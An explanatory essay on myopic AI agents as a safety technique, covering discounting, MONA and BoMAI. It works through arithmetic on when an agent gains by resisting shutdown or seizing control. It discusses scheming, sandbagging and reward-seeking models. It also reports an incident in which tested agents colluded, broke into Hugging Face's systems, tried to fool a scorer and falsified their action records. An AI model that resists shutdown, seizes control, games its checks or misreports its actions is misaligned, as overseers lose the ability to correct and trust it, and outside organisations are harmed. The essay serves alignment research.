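# Myopic AI agents: short planning horizons as a safety technique, and the foresight needed to avoid catastrophic conflict

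## What is a myopic agent, and what is catastrophic conflict?

A myopic agent is an artificial agent that gives no weight to what happens after a short period, such as its current step or task. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have proposed building such agents on purpose. Deceiving an overseer (the person, group or system that judges the agent's work), gathering power and resisting shutdown usually have immediate drawbacks and later benefits, so an agent that ignores those later benefits has little reason to do any of them. Other researchers study how AI systems could end up in destructive conflicts with one another or with people. Avoiding such conflicts often requires a party to consider the distant consequences that a myopic agent ignores.

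### Reward, episodes and discounting

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, such as a move on a board, a keystroke or a whole page of text. Its policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on everything it has observed and done so far. A reward function gives each step a numerical score, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to high scores. An episode is one bounded run of a task, after which the training program adds up the rewards and resets the environment.

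Rewards arrive at different times, so the designer has to decide how much a late one counts. The usual method multiplies each further step's reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma). Economists and game theorists do the same for people and firms and often write the factor δ (delta). The quantity that training pushes up is the discounted return from step t onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

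With γ = 1, a reward counts in full however late it arrives. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value, and one fifty steps away for about 0.5%. With γ = 0, every term after the first drops out, leaving only the current step's reward, Gₜ = rₜ. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, equates this case with a planning horizon of one step.

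A toy case from *Open Problems with Myopia*, a research post, shows how the preferred action changes with γ. Pressing a button gives the agent +1 in the present round and −10 in the next, while leaving it alone gives 0 in both. If each round counts as one step, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ. The two choices tie at γ = 0.1, so the agent presses when γ is lower and leaves the button alone when it is higher. For example, pressing is worth 1 at γ = 0, 0.5 at γ = 0.05 and −4 at γ = 0.5. The agent at γ = 0 may predict the −10 perfectly and still press, because the −10 is multiplied by zero in the sum it maximises.

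Discounting makes an agent give less weight to later rewards, and the end of an episode makes it give no weight to anything afterward. An agent trained with γ = 1 on episodes of 100 steps weighs reward at the hundredth step as heavily as reward at the first, but ignores the hundred-and-first. For large language models, the end of the episode probably matters more than discounting, since developers commonly give them a single reward at that point. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, a group that studies AI misbehaviour, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. By this definition, a model that writes code and then earns a separate reward for finding mistakes in it goes through two episodes, even if both take place in one conversation. Several conversations that earn one joint reward make up a single episode.

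The length of a step varies just as much, so planning "one step ahead" can mean planning for a fraction of a second or for an afternoon's work. Farquhar and colleagues count a step as lasting until the next reward or the next response from the environment. In one of their experiments, a single step is writing a whole set of tests for a program.

### Five things that go by the name of horizon

People can mean several different quantities when they call a system short-sighted, and an invented case helps to separate them. *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post by Arun for Redwood Research, imagines a forecasting model named Requiem in 2032. Its forecasts for one or two weeks ahead are excellent, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters. In August, a user asks it about a presidential election in November. The answer reads better than Requiem's short-range work, but later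 events don't support its reasoning. This happens because, during training, developers could check a forecast against events only if the question resolved within about a month. For longer-range questions, a second model graded the answer immediately on how good it looked.

The limit used in training is the longest delay after which a result can still reinforce the action that caused it, here about a month. Developers choose this limit, which is a property of the training process. The horizon of concern is a property of the trained agent, and it is how far ahead the agent tries to influence outcomes. Requiem's seems to extend only to the grade it gets soon after answering. The horizon of prediction is how far ahead an agent can forecast, whether or not it cares about what it forecasts. In Arun's story, Requiem was largely capable of good three-month forecasts, but nobody had managed to elicit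 them. Another time span is how long an action's effects last, which no designer sets. For example, a published forecast can sway voters, and the winner of the election governs for years.

Any two of these can occur separately. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, meaning short-sightedness in the system's own goals, and says that the training may produce the cognition but does not guarantee it. In *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "incentivized episode" to mean the period that training directly pressures a model to care about, and asks why a model might develop goals that extend beyond it.

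We also can't tell much about an agent's foresight from the fact that it cares only about the near term. Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent with short-sighted training may "know" how to carry out an undetectable cheat over several steps and still not "choose" it, because it does not "care" about the later returns. Similarly, someone who neglects a pension may care little about old age or may picture it badly, and the neglect looks the same from outside. The difference matters a good deal for AI systems, because a designer can still use the forecasts of a system that is indifferent to the future but can't get forecasts from one that is unable to make them.

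The "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports for new models is a fifth kind of horizon, the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, also uses "horizon" to mean the length of the work when it describes small error rates per step compounding as the horizon grows. The length of task a model can complete doesn't determine its horizon of concern, which might be one step for a model that can finish a day's programming and might extend into the distant future for a model that is poor at long tasks.

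"Myopia" also has a second meaning. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses the word for training on users' immediate satisfaction, such as their ratings of a conversation, at the expense of what benefits them over the years. The short-sightedness is in the human feedback, and the paper proposes aligning systems with long-term well-being instead. A system could have this problem at any value of γ.

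### How the proposal developed

Myopic agents were built before they were proposed as a safety technique. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and scores its actions. The agent takes whichever action it expects the person to score highest in the next step. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that a user could teach an agent a backflip this way without being able to do one. Looking one step ahead can be enough because people often use their own foresight when scoring an action, judging it partly by where it seems to lead.

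In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which would take the action that an overseer would most approve of, rather than the one that leads to the best measured result. Later proposals return to this idea.

Leike and colleagues discussed myopic reinforcement learning in a short section on alternatives to the plan they preferred. They reasoned that an agent which maximises only the present reward has no incentive to carry out long plans or to accept a loss now for a gain later. It might therefore be less prone to faults such as disabling its own monitoring, where the benefit takes several steps to arrive. They also acknowledged drawbacks. Reinforcement learning normally works out which early actions deserve credit for a good result, but with a myopic agent the user has to do this, which limits how inventive the agent can be. The user also becomes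 responsible for avoiding harmful long-term consequences. This responsibility is more serious when the possible harm is a war.

Between 2019 and 2021 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, connected myopia with deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Such a system trades present reward for that later goal, so a system whose goals cover only the present step should have no reason to deceive. *Open Problems with Myopia*, which is part of this line of work, explains the reasoning and several ways it fails, and acknowledges that nobody could yet define myopic cognition precisely. In 2020 Richard Ngo had questioned the value of the whole approach, arguing that a system might learn to optimise within its context regardless of the limit used in training.

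Google DeepMind returned to the idea in January 2025 with MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method rewards each action immediately, and the reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three small settings as a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward through behaviour its designer did not want. They did not recommend it for the systems of the day, but offered it as preparation for far more capable ones. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces one of the three experiments and builds on it. In posts from 2026, Redwood Research instead treats a short horizon as something that may arise unplanned in a system that seeks reward, and asks what dangers and uses would follow.

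### Conflict that every side would rather avoid

A conflict is costly here if every party would have preferred some other outcome that was available to them all. Suppose two AI systems dispute a resource worth 100. A fight gives each an even chance of taking all of it and costs each 20, so each can expect 50 − 20 = 30. Both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30, such as an even split. One reason capable parties might still fight is the commitment problem, in which they would prefer a peaceful deal but cannot bind themselves to keep it.

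The definition excludes some conflicts. If one side values the other's loss for its own sake, there may be no deal that both prefer, and the conflict is not costly to the side that wanted it. Whether a conflict fits the definition also depends on who counts as a party. Two AI systems could each better achieve their own goals through a war that ruins the people they work for.

A conflict is catastrophic when the loss is very large and irreversible. If two pricing programs undercut each other until both sellers lose money, the conflict is costly but not catastrophic, because the owners can switch the programs off and recover. A war that kills a large part of humanity, or leaves the survivors with no say over their future, is catastrophic because nobody can reverse the loss.

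The standard example is a "flash war". The name recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour. Two rival states might let AI systems run their air defences, with each system responding to the other's moves within seconds. One system mistakes a radar test for preparation for an attack and raises its alert level. The other detects the alert and moves its launchers, the first jams the launchers' communications, and after sixty such exchanges missiles are launched. Neither government wanted this, and each move may have looked like the best available reply to the previous one.

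The whole sequence might take only four minutes, but discounting depends on the number of steps, not the time they take. If each exchange is one step and γ = 0.9, a loss of 1,000 sixty exchanges away weighs less than a gain of 2 now. At γ = 0, the loss has no weight. An agent whose horizon is the whole episode might do better, provided the episode is long enough to include the war.

Technical work on alignment has mostly set this problem aside. Leike and colleagues considered only how to align a single agent with a single user. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable systems, excludes "structural risks" because they often call for new norms or institutions that a developer can hardly supply. These risks are harms that arise between several people, organisations or AI systems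 and that better alignment of any one system would not have prevented. Four of the researchers behind MONA also worked on the plan, so the omission looks like a division of labour. But it means that researchers have mostly tested short horizons on one agent at a time.

*Open Problems with Myopia* treats pressing the button as the reassuring choice, because an agent that gives up +1 today for the sake of the next round is already making the kind of trade that deception depends on. But if the −10 stands for a war, pressing the button is disastrous. A limit that removes an agent's motive for long schemes may also remove its motive to avoid a distant catastrophe, and if training never rewards looking ahead, the agent may lose the ability to see one coming. The question is whether designers can build a system that has a motive to avoid catastrophe but none to scheme, or one that at least lets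 someone else act on what it can foresee.

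## Why might a short horizon make an AI system safer?

The safety argument for short horizons depends on the delay between seeking resources and benefiting from them. Suppose an agent could either get on with its task or try to gain control of more money and computers. Trying to gain control takes time away from work that earns reward now, and the attempt might fail. The benefits come later, when the agent uses the extra resources. Many researchers expect capable agents with very different goals to seek money and computers because these help with almost any goal, a tendency they call instrumental convergence. An agent that ignores later benefits would consider only the reward it loses now by seeking them.

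An AI that hides its goal also gives up something now for a later benefit. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines a model that developers train to help with scientific research, but which learns to follow its own curiosity even when that means being dishonest. If it wants to satisfy its curiosity over all time, it has a reason to hold back during tests, because the developers might otherwise retrain it or shut it down. But if it cares only about the present episode, it loses by holding back, so it would follow its curiosity openly, even knowing that this will earn a negative reward. The developers would then discover its goal.

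### Resisting shutdown, in numbers

How much an agent gains by preventing its own shutdown depends on its horizon. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step, and after each step there is a 1% chance that its operators shut it down for good. The present step is worth 1. The next is worth 0.99γ, because the agent has a 99% chance of still running and discounts that step's reward by a factor of γ. The step after that is worth (0.99γ)², and the total over all steps is 1/(1 − 0.99γ). If the agent removed the risk of shutdown, the total would be 1/(1 − γ).

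| γ | Value with a 1% risk of shutdown | Value with no risk | Gain from removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 1,000 | 909 |

The agent resists shutdown only if it would gain more reward than it gives up. If disabling the off switch takes one step in which the agent would otherwise earn 1, resisting is well worth it at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 the agent would give up at most a fiftieth of one step's reward to resist, and at γ = 0 nothing.

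An agent with γ = 0 is indifferent to its off switch rather than motivated to preserve it, so if the quickest way of doing a task happens to break the switch, the agent has no reason to choose a slower one. It is also indifferent only if shutdown comes after it has collected its reward for the current step. If the operators try to shut it down before then, it can gain immediate reward by stopping them. An agent that counts reward in full over an episode of 100 steps would lose the reward from the remaining 90 steps if it were shut down after the tenth.

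Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, applies similar arithmetic to an agent that could permanently seize control from people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that can match or exceed people at solving problems of any kind.) An agent that cooperates earns 1 per step and faces a fixed probability p of shutdown at each one. An agent that confronts its operators pays a one-time cost C and earns nothing in that step, but then earns 1 per step for ever with no risk. Confronting is therefore worth γ/(1 − γ) − C, and cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). When C = 0, the two are equal at

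γ* = (1 − √p)/(1 − p)

and the agent confronts if its discount factor is higher than this. For a 1% risk of shutdown, the threshold is about 0.91.

This threshold exists only because confronting makes the agent miss a step's reward, even when C is 0. That missed reward is also why confronting at γ = 0.99 is worth 99, rather than the 100 the agent would have if the risk were removed without any loss. If it could take over without losing any reward, it would gain by doing so at any γ above 0. The largest C at which confronting is still worthwhile for the agent varies widely. Saklakov calculates that it is 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward, at γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk. At γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, it is 3.74. At γ = 0.5, the agent would lose by confronting even if C were 0 and the chance of shutdown were 50% at every step.

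The model assumes that the chance of shutdown stays the same however the agent behaves, that the agent's reward doesn't penalize harming people, and that a takeover always succeeds. The last assumption makes a large difference. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, an agent at γ = 0.99 with a 1% risk of shutdown would need about a 51% chance of success before it tried, and one at γ = 0.95 would need about 88%. A later part of the paper lets people strike first, but it still has only one agent and one human authority. Saklakov calls the model "simplistic", and it isn't evidence of how real systems behave. A language model that gets one reward at the end of a task has no obvious γ. The calculation still shows that patience can turn a small risk of shutdown into a large incentive to take over.

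### Two ways to design the horizon

In both cases so far, the agent has a low γ. Researchers have also proposed other designs that would keep distant benefits out of an agent's decisions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes separating the world in which the agent acts from the model in which it plans. At each step, the agent uses what it has learned to forecast the next N steps and finds the sequence of actions that earns the most reward within them. It takes the first action, then makes a new forecast and plans again. The agent can keep acting indefinitely, but when it chooses an action, it never considers anything beyond the next N steps.

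Holtman expects a short horizon to make oversight easier, because the agent will never invest in a new capability that pays off only after more than N steps. People trying to work out where its actions are leading have fewer possibilities to consider. Mistakes in the reward function also matter less if they concern events that can happen only in the far future. If people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its failure to look ahead, though so could any other opponent.

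The horizon moves forward with the agent instead of staying fixed at the end of an episode. With N = 10, the agent gives no weight to an accident 50 steps away until 40 steps have passed, when it may be too late to prevent it. The agent could also become powerful without ever planning to, for example by buying a little more computing power every few steps because each purchase pays for itself within ten steps.

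In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) instead restrict what the agent can affect before its rewards run out. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), places the computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The computer prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn 0. The agent tries to maximise only the current episode's reward.

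Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to leave the room and do something that would eventually give the agent control of the world. The agent would gain nothing from this plan, even if it could see exactly how to carry it out, because it would have received every reward it optimizes for by the time the operator left. The episode could contain many steps, and the agent could plan across all of them. It has no reason to seek power outside the room because the sealed door keeps its effects on the outside world from reaching its rewards in time. It does have a reason to keep the operator from leaving early, since the remaining steps would then earn nothing, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it may seek power inside the room.

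Two difficulties remain even if the room is perfectly sealed. While the agent is still learning how the world works, it may wrongly believe that outside events can affect its reward. It may also come to believe that the number stored in the computer's memory is its real reward. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's past experience fits this belief as well as the correct one.

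Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by making the agent favour explanations that need little memory during an episode. An explanation that tracks changes in the outside world should need more memory than one that treats it as frozen until the door opens. They assume this holds for every sufficiently accurate explanation. From this assumption, they prove that the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless explanations approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases. Their evidence for the assumption is thin. As a proof of concept, they cite a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, where the better agents used more memory in larger environments.

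"Eventually" could also be a long time. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), gives only informal reasons to expect safe behaviour before that point. Nobody could build the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternative worlds. The design is useful as a worked example of what the safety argument requires. The period the agent cares about has to end before gaining power could benefit it, and the agent has to believe this.

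### Goals that end with the episode

Both designs specify the agent's horizon in advance. Developers of large language models can't set it as directly, because a model's goals emerge from training and may not match what the developers rewarded. Carlsmith therefore compares goals that stop at the end of the "incentivized episode" with goals that extend beyond it. The incentivized episode is the period that training pressures a model to care about.

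If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the episode can't be longer than six months, because no update to the model can reflect anything that happens after 1 July. The episode may be much shorter. It also needn't match a natural unit such as a conversation, so developers have to trace which results affect the updates.

Carlsmith mainly compares two models that both try to score well in training. A reward-seeker wants reward on the episode for its own sake, while what he calls a schemer wants good scores as a way to gain power later. If no AI system will be able to take over within the next six months, a reward-seeker with a shorter episode has no reason to prepare for a takeover or help another system prepare, but a schemer might start preparing immediately. If the reward-seeker found evidence that other systems were planning a takeover, and revealing this would earn it reward, it would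 have a reason to tell people.

A reward-seeker should also be easier to test than a schemer. Developers can offer it reward for behaving badly and see whether it accepts. They don't know what to offer a schemer, and it might wait for a better opportunity anyway. If developers test whether a model can break into a particular computer, and can check whether it succeeded, a reward-seeker will do its best because failing would earn it less reward. A schemer might fail deliberately to hide its abilities, or give up some reward to sabotage research that could help people control later systems.

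These advantages depend on the model having the right kind of goal, and whether training produces such goals is a separate question. They are also far from enough to ensure good behaviour. Carlsmith expects a reward-seeker to take control of its own reward process if it can do so in time to benefit.

### Harm that pays within the horizon

An agent with a short horizon can still have a reason to deceive. BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this fault manageable because operators who discover a bad answer can change their questions and try again. This assumes that the operators survive their mistakes. If they follow a convincing but faulty plan for a power station or a weapon, the harm may be irreversible, even though the agent was only maximizing its score.

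Threats can also work quickly. Holtman gives the example of an agent designed to maximize paperclip production, using another of his designs, which has a stop button. The design removes the agent's direct incentive to protect itself from shutdown. But the agent might still threaten people to make them help, and it might first block access to the button to make the threat more likely to work. A short horizon rules out this plan only if people would take longer than N steps to give in. Holtman concludes that no single technique can remove every risk and that a powerful agent needs several independent safeguards.

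The protection also weakens quickly as the horizon gets longer. Suppose the agent with a 1% chance of shutdown after each step counts reward in full for a fixed number of steps and ignores everything later. It gains nothing by removing the risk if its horizon is one step, but it gains 0.44 with ten steps and 36.6 with 100. Going from ten steps to 100 increases the gain more than eightyfold because the agent has both more reward to lose and more chances of losing it.

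Developers have commercial reasons to lengthen episodes. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants a model to make it a lot of money over the next year. Developers could also lengthen episodes by accident. If they sometimes go back and change the rewards for old episodes, a model might learn to care that nobody ever edits the rewards recorded in a database. It would then have a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely, even though each task was short.

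An episode's length in days can also be misleading, because the risk depends on how much a system can achieve before the episode ends. In Carlsmith's example, a takeover becomes possible after six months, but this time could shrink as AI systems become faster and more numerous. Even at today's speeds, 1,200 agents working in parallel for a day do more than three years of work between them.

### The Hugging Face incident

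In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working with them spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join the attack.

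The attack began with agents trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their actions and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, but OpenAI had not included this check. The agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how the scorer worked, and METR found that this seemed to matter more to them than stealing answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, but joined anyway. Some also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, their stated reasons for this were always about fooling the scorer rather than people.

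One interpretation is that these agents had goals confined to their own episodes, and carried out the attack to get a passing score before their runs ended. If so, the incident shows that a system can have a reason to deceive and to break into another organisation's computers without wanting anything beyond its current task. In arguments for myopia, the benefit of deception usually comes later, but these agents expected to benefit as soon as the scorer read their records. A short horizon would have removed the incentive only if it had ended before the score arrived.

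Other evidence fits this interpretation less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would give the group information but might make them fail their own task. Some of these agents had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their budgets or believed they had already disqualified themselves, but that doesn't explain why they helped. Some arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended, when it could no longer improve their own scores. METR also reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". They may have cared about the group's success as well as their own, or training may have taught them to cooperate out of habit, with little calculation about reward.

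The messages also outlasted the agents that wrote them. An agent that started on 11 July could continue work that others had begun three days earlier, so the group's project could last longer than any one agent's part in it. Ending an episode stops one agent from acting, but others can still use what it left behind.

METR's findings are somewhat uncertain because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. They also did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. In the records, agents reason about a score they expected within days, but we can't tell from the records whether training gave those agents a short horizon of concern.

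## Does short-sighted training produce a short-sighted system?

Training changes a system according to how it behaves, and several motives can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model at the end of each task if its program passes a set of tests. The model might learn to want the reward for the present task, or it might learn to want the developer to release it next month and pass the tests because that helps. Either motive leads it to pass, so the rewards don't reveal which one it has.

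Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that would do well in training but extend different distances into the future. The shortest covers only the reward credited to the model's current action, and a slightly longer one covers reward over the whole episode. When a language model gets a single reward at the end, every action in the episode earns the same credit, so these two motives produce identical behaviour. A method that credits actions separately, such as MONA, favours the shorter motive but doesn't guarantee it, because the model might instead learn a mix of habits that happen to score well.

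A model could also want to influence what the company's AI systems do after release, and give up reward now to do so. One argument against expecting training to produce motives as long-term as a schemer's is that training never requires them. A schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its distant goal, and this extra reasoning earns no more reward, so it may fade during training.

But developers also select models by testing them for bad behaviour and retraining or discarding those that show it. A model that optimises only for the present episode is the easiest to catch this way. If developers keep retraining until their tests find nothing, they may end up with a model that optimises for passing the tests.

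### A second round of selection

A small experiment shows how selection outside the main training process can undo the effect of training with a short time horizon. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had an agent play the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. At each step the agent cooperated or defected, and its reward depended on that choice and its previous one.

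| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −½ per step after the first. With the discount factor γ set to 0, the agent should ignore the later loss and defect. A training method fails the test if the agent cooperates more often than it defects.

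With REINFORCE, a simple method that makes an action more likely when it earns more reward, agents almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained at γ = 0, but many populations now learned to cooperate. This failure was more common with larger populations, of up to 1,000 learners, and with shorter intervals between copying.

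A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting earns ½ on the first step and −½ on each step after that, while one that keeps cooperating earns 0. Unless the comparison falls on the first step, the cooperator scores higher and the program may copy it. Copying therefore favours behaviour that increases later reward, even though each learner's own updates ignore later reward. When Krueger and colleagues replaced copying with another outer method, which maximised total reward over several steps, agents again learned to cooperate, but they did not when the total covered only one step.

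Population-based training sometimes failed even when it compared learners after every step, so a longer time scale can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspected that the method also exploited a correlation between cooperation and higher rewards, which arises because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a step ago too.

The researchers tested this explanation with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. If the agent's previous choices were evenly mixed, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. In 10 of 30 runs, with γ = 0 and no population or outer process, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and both estimates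 stayed near −0.07. Some agents kept cooperating when the runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

The Q-learning failures occurred under unusual starting conditions. The agent started with its previous choice set to "cooperate" and with one artificial memory of defecting after a defection. Without these conditions, it always learned to defect.

None of these agents had a plan or anything much like a motive. In the main experiments, a single number determined the probability of defecting. The results show that a method with γ = 0 can produce behaviour that sacrifices present reward for later reward, but not that it produces an agent that cares about the future. The behaviour may still be a designer's immediate concern. Setting γ to 0 limits one part of the training process, and any other process that compares learners over a longer period can reward the behaviour this limit was meant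 to leave unrewarded.

As a fix, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so one that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to nearly the level of ordinary training, and every Q-learning run passed. It worked less well when the program compared learners in populations of ten after every step, and those learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

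Context swapping failed as a fix in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. The recommender was scored on how well it predicted which kind of article a user would click. Showing an article increased the user's interest in that topic and affected whether similar users came back, so the recommender could improve its score by making its audience more predictable. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Context swapping did little to reduce these changes, probably because the copies of the environment became so different that no single recommender suited them all.

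AI companies carry out a similar outer selection by hand when they compare training runs, reuse the settings that worked and choose which model to release. They compare far fewer candidates than a population of 1,000, so the selection pressure may be weak. But their decisions can depend on results that arrive months after an episode ends, even when γ is set to 0.

### Why an agent that wants only present reward might wait

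An agent that cares only about present reward may still sometimes act as if it cared about later reward. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gives an agent +1 reward now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that ignores the next episode should press the button, but the post gives several lines of reasoning that could lead it not to.

One depends on superrationality, the idea that similar reasoners facing the same choice should expect to make the same decision. The agent in each episode is nearly the same as the one before it. If it presses the button, it should expect that its predecessor pressed too, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9. If it leaves the button alone, it should expect that its predecessor did the same, for a total of 0. Leaving the button alone therefore looks better by 9, and the whole benefit arrives in the current episode.

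The agent doesn't have to be certain about its predecessor. On this reasoning, it does better by waiting whenever its estimate of the chance that its predecessor pressed is more than 10 percentage points higher if it presses than if it waits. For example, it might put that chance at 60% if it presses and 40% if it waits. Pressing is then worth 1 − 6 = −5, and waiting is worth −4.

The post's wording can be confusing here. The "+9" benefit is the difference between 0 and −9, not a reward the agent receives. The post also says the agent has a "discount rate of zero" where it should say a discount factor of zero. In economics, a discount rate of zero means counting future rewards in full. Finally, the post concludes that agents might accept the argument and "press the button", but an agent that accepted the argument would not press it.

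An agent may also wait because it doesn't know which step it is at. Suppose pressing still earns +1 but now takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 should press. If it thinks there is a probability q that it is already past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10q, so it should wait when q is above 10%. This is the formula from the original example with q in place of γ. Uncertainty about the current step can thus make an agent that puts no weight on the future behave exactly like one that does. An AI system might be similarly unsure whether it is still in training, and behave well in case it is.

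Uncertainty about identity can have the same effect. Two selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma each earn 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other earns −1. Now suppose the game has a 50% chance of swapping their choices before paying them. If only one chooses to defect, each earns 0.5 on average. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player chooses. It earns 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator, and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector.

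The last line of reasoning uses an environment with two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the present agent +1. DEFERENCE gives the present agent -1 and the agent in the previous episode +10. An agent that already exists seems to do better by pressing STOP. But the previous agent may be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, and would prefer a successor that presses DEFERENCE. If the present agent might be inside that simulation, it has a reason to give up reward for the previous agent's benefit. Similarly, a newly released model might defer to the goals of earlier versions because it believes they would not otherwise have let it exist.

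It isn't clear what would replace these rewards in a real case of deception. The post suggests that the agent might value its own existence or the small chance of release. These routes also require a system that reasons about copies of itself in quite a specific way.

An agent could also care only about the present and still want the wrong thing, such as not to press the button. According to the post, every sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, so knowing that a system is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

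### Would training remove this reasoning?

A commenter on the post argues that the usual way of training reward-seeking agents would discourage these trades. By the time the agent chooses, its predecessor has already chosen. If the predecessor pressed, the agent gets −9 for pressing and −10 for waiting. If the predecessor waited, the agent gets 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting. Pressing earns one more in both cases, so an update that credits each choice with the reward from its own episode makes pressing more likely. Even if an agent reasoned its way into waiting, training would gradually remove the habit.

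This is a good reply for situations that resemble those in training. It is weaker when selection compares whole agents over longer periods, as in Krueger and colleagues' populations, and the commenter accepts that collusion might then appear. Training may also do little about an agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation, because updates won't correct the suspicion if it leads to behaviour that earns reward anyway. Once training ends, there are no more updates to penalise new conclusions the agent reaches.

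The strength of the correction also depends on how much reward is lost in the trade. Waiting at the button loses one unit of reward every time, but some favours lose almost none. Redwood Research considers a group of actions by one model that together seize control of the reward system. If each action is chosen only to maximise its own reward, the last ones gain nothing by rewarding the earlier ones that helped. In theory, training selects for agents that don't return such favours. But once a system controls the rewards, it can reward every action that helped while giving up very little, so even a slight regard for the other actions could be enough to keep the bargain. Redwood Research is therefore not much reassured by the theoretical difficulty of cooperating across actions.

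### Limiting how an agent reasons

If rewards can't reliably remove this reasoning, designers could try to limit it directly. *Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a "dumb decision theory", a rule for choosing actions that deliberately ignores some considerations. An agent using this rule would always defect against copies of itself and break any deal with its past or future selves. It would never doubt which step it was in, and would never pay because someone might be simulating it. It would never turn itself into an agent without these limits, or build one.

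Causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, already does much of this because it counts only what an action causes. Pressing the button can't change what the predecessor did, so a causal agent that cares only about the present episode presses it. But causal decision theory alone doesn't remove the problem of the uncertain step, since pressing would cause a loss to an agent past step 1,000. According to the post, causal agents would probably also break the last rule. Agents that can keep deals with copies of themselves often earn more, so a causal agent would have a reason to turn itself into that kind of agent.

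*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a stricter version. An agent using LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, starts with a map of what causes what, in which the agent or its designer has labelled agents' decisions. The agent cuts every link through which its action could affect another agent's decision or its own future decisions, then picks the best action on the altered map. It can still predict what other agents will do, but it plans as if its actions could not influence their decisions.

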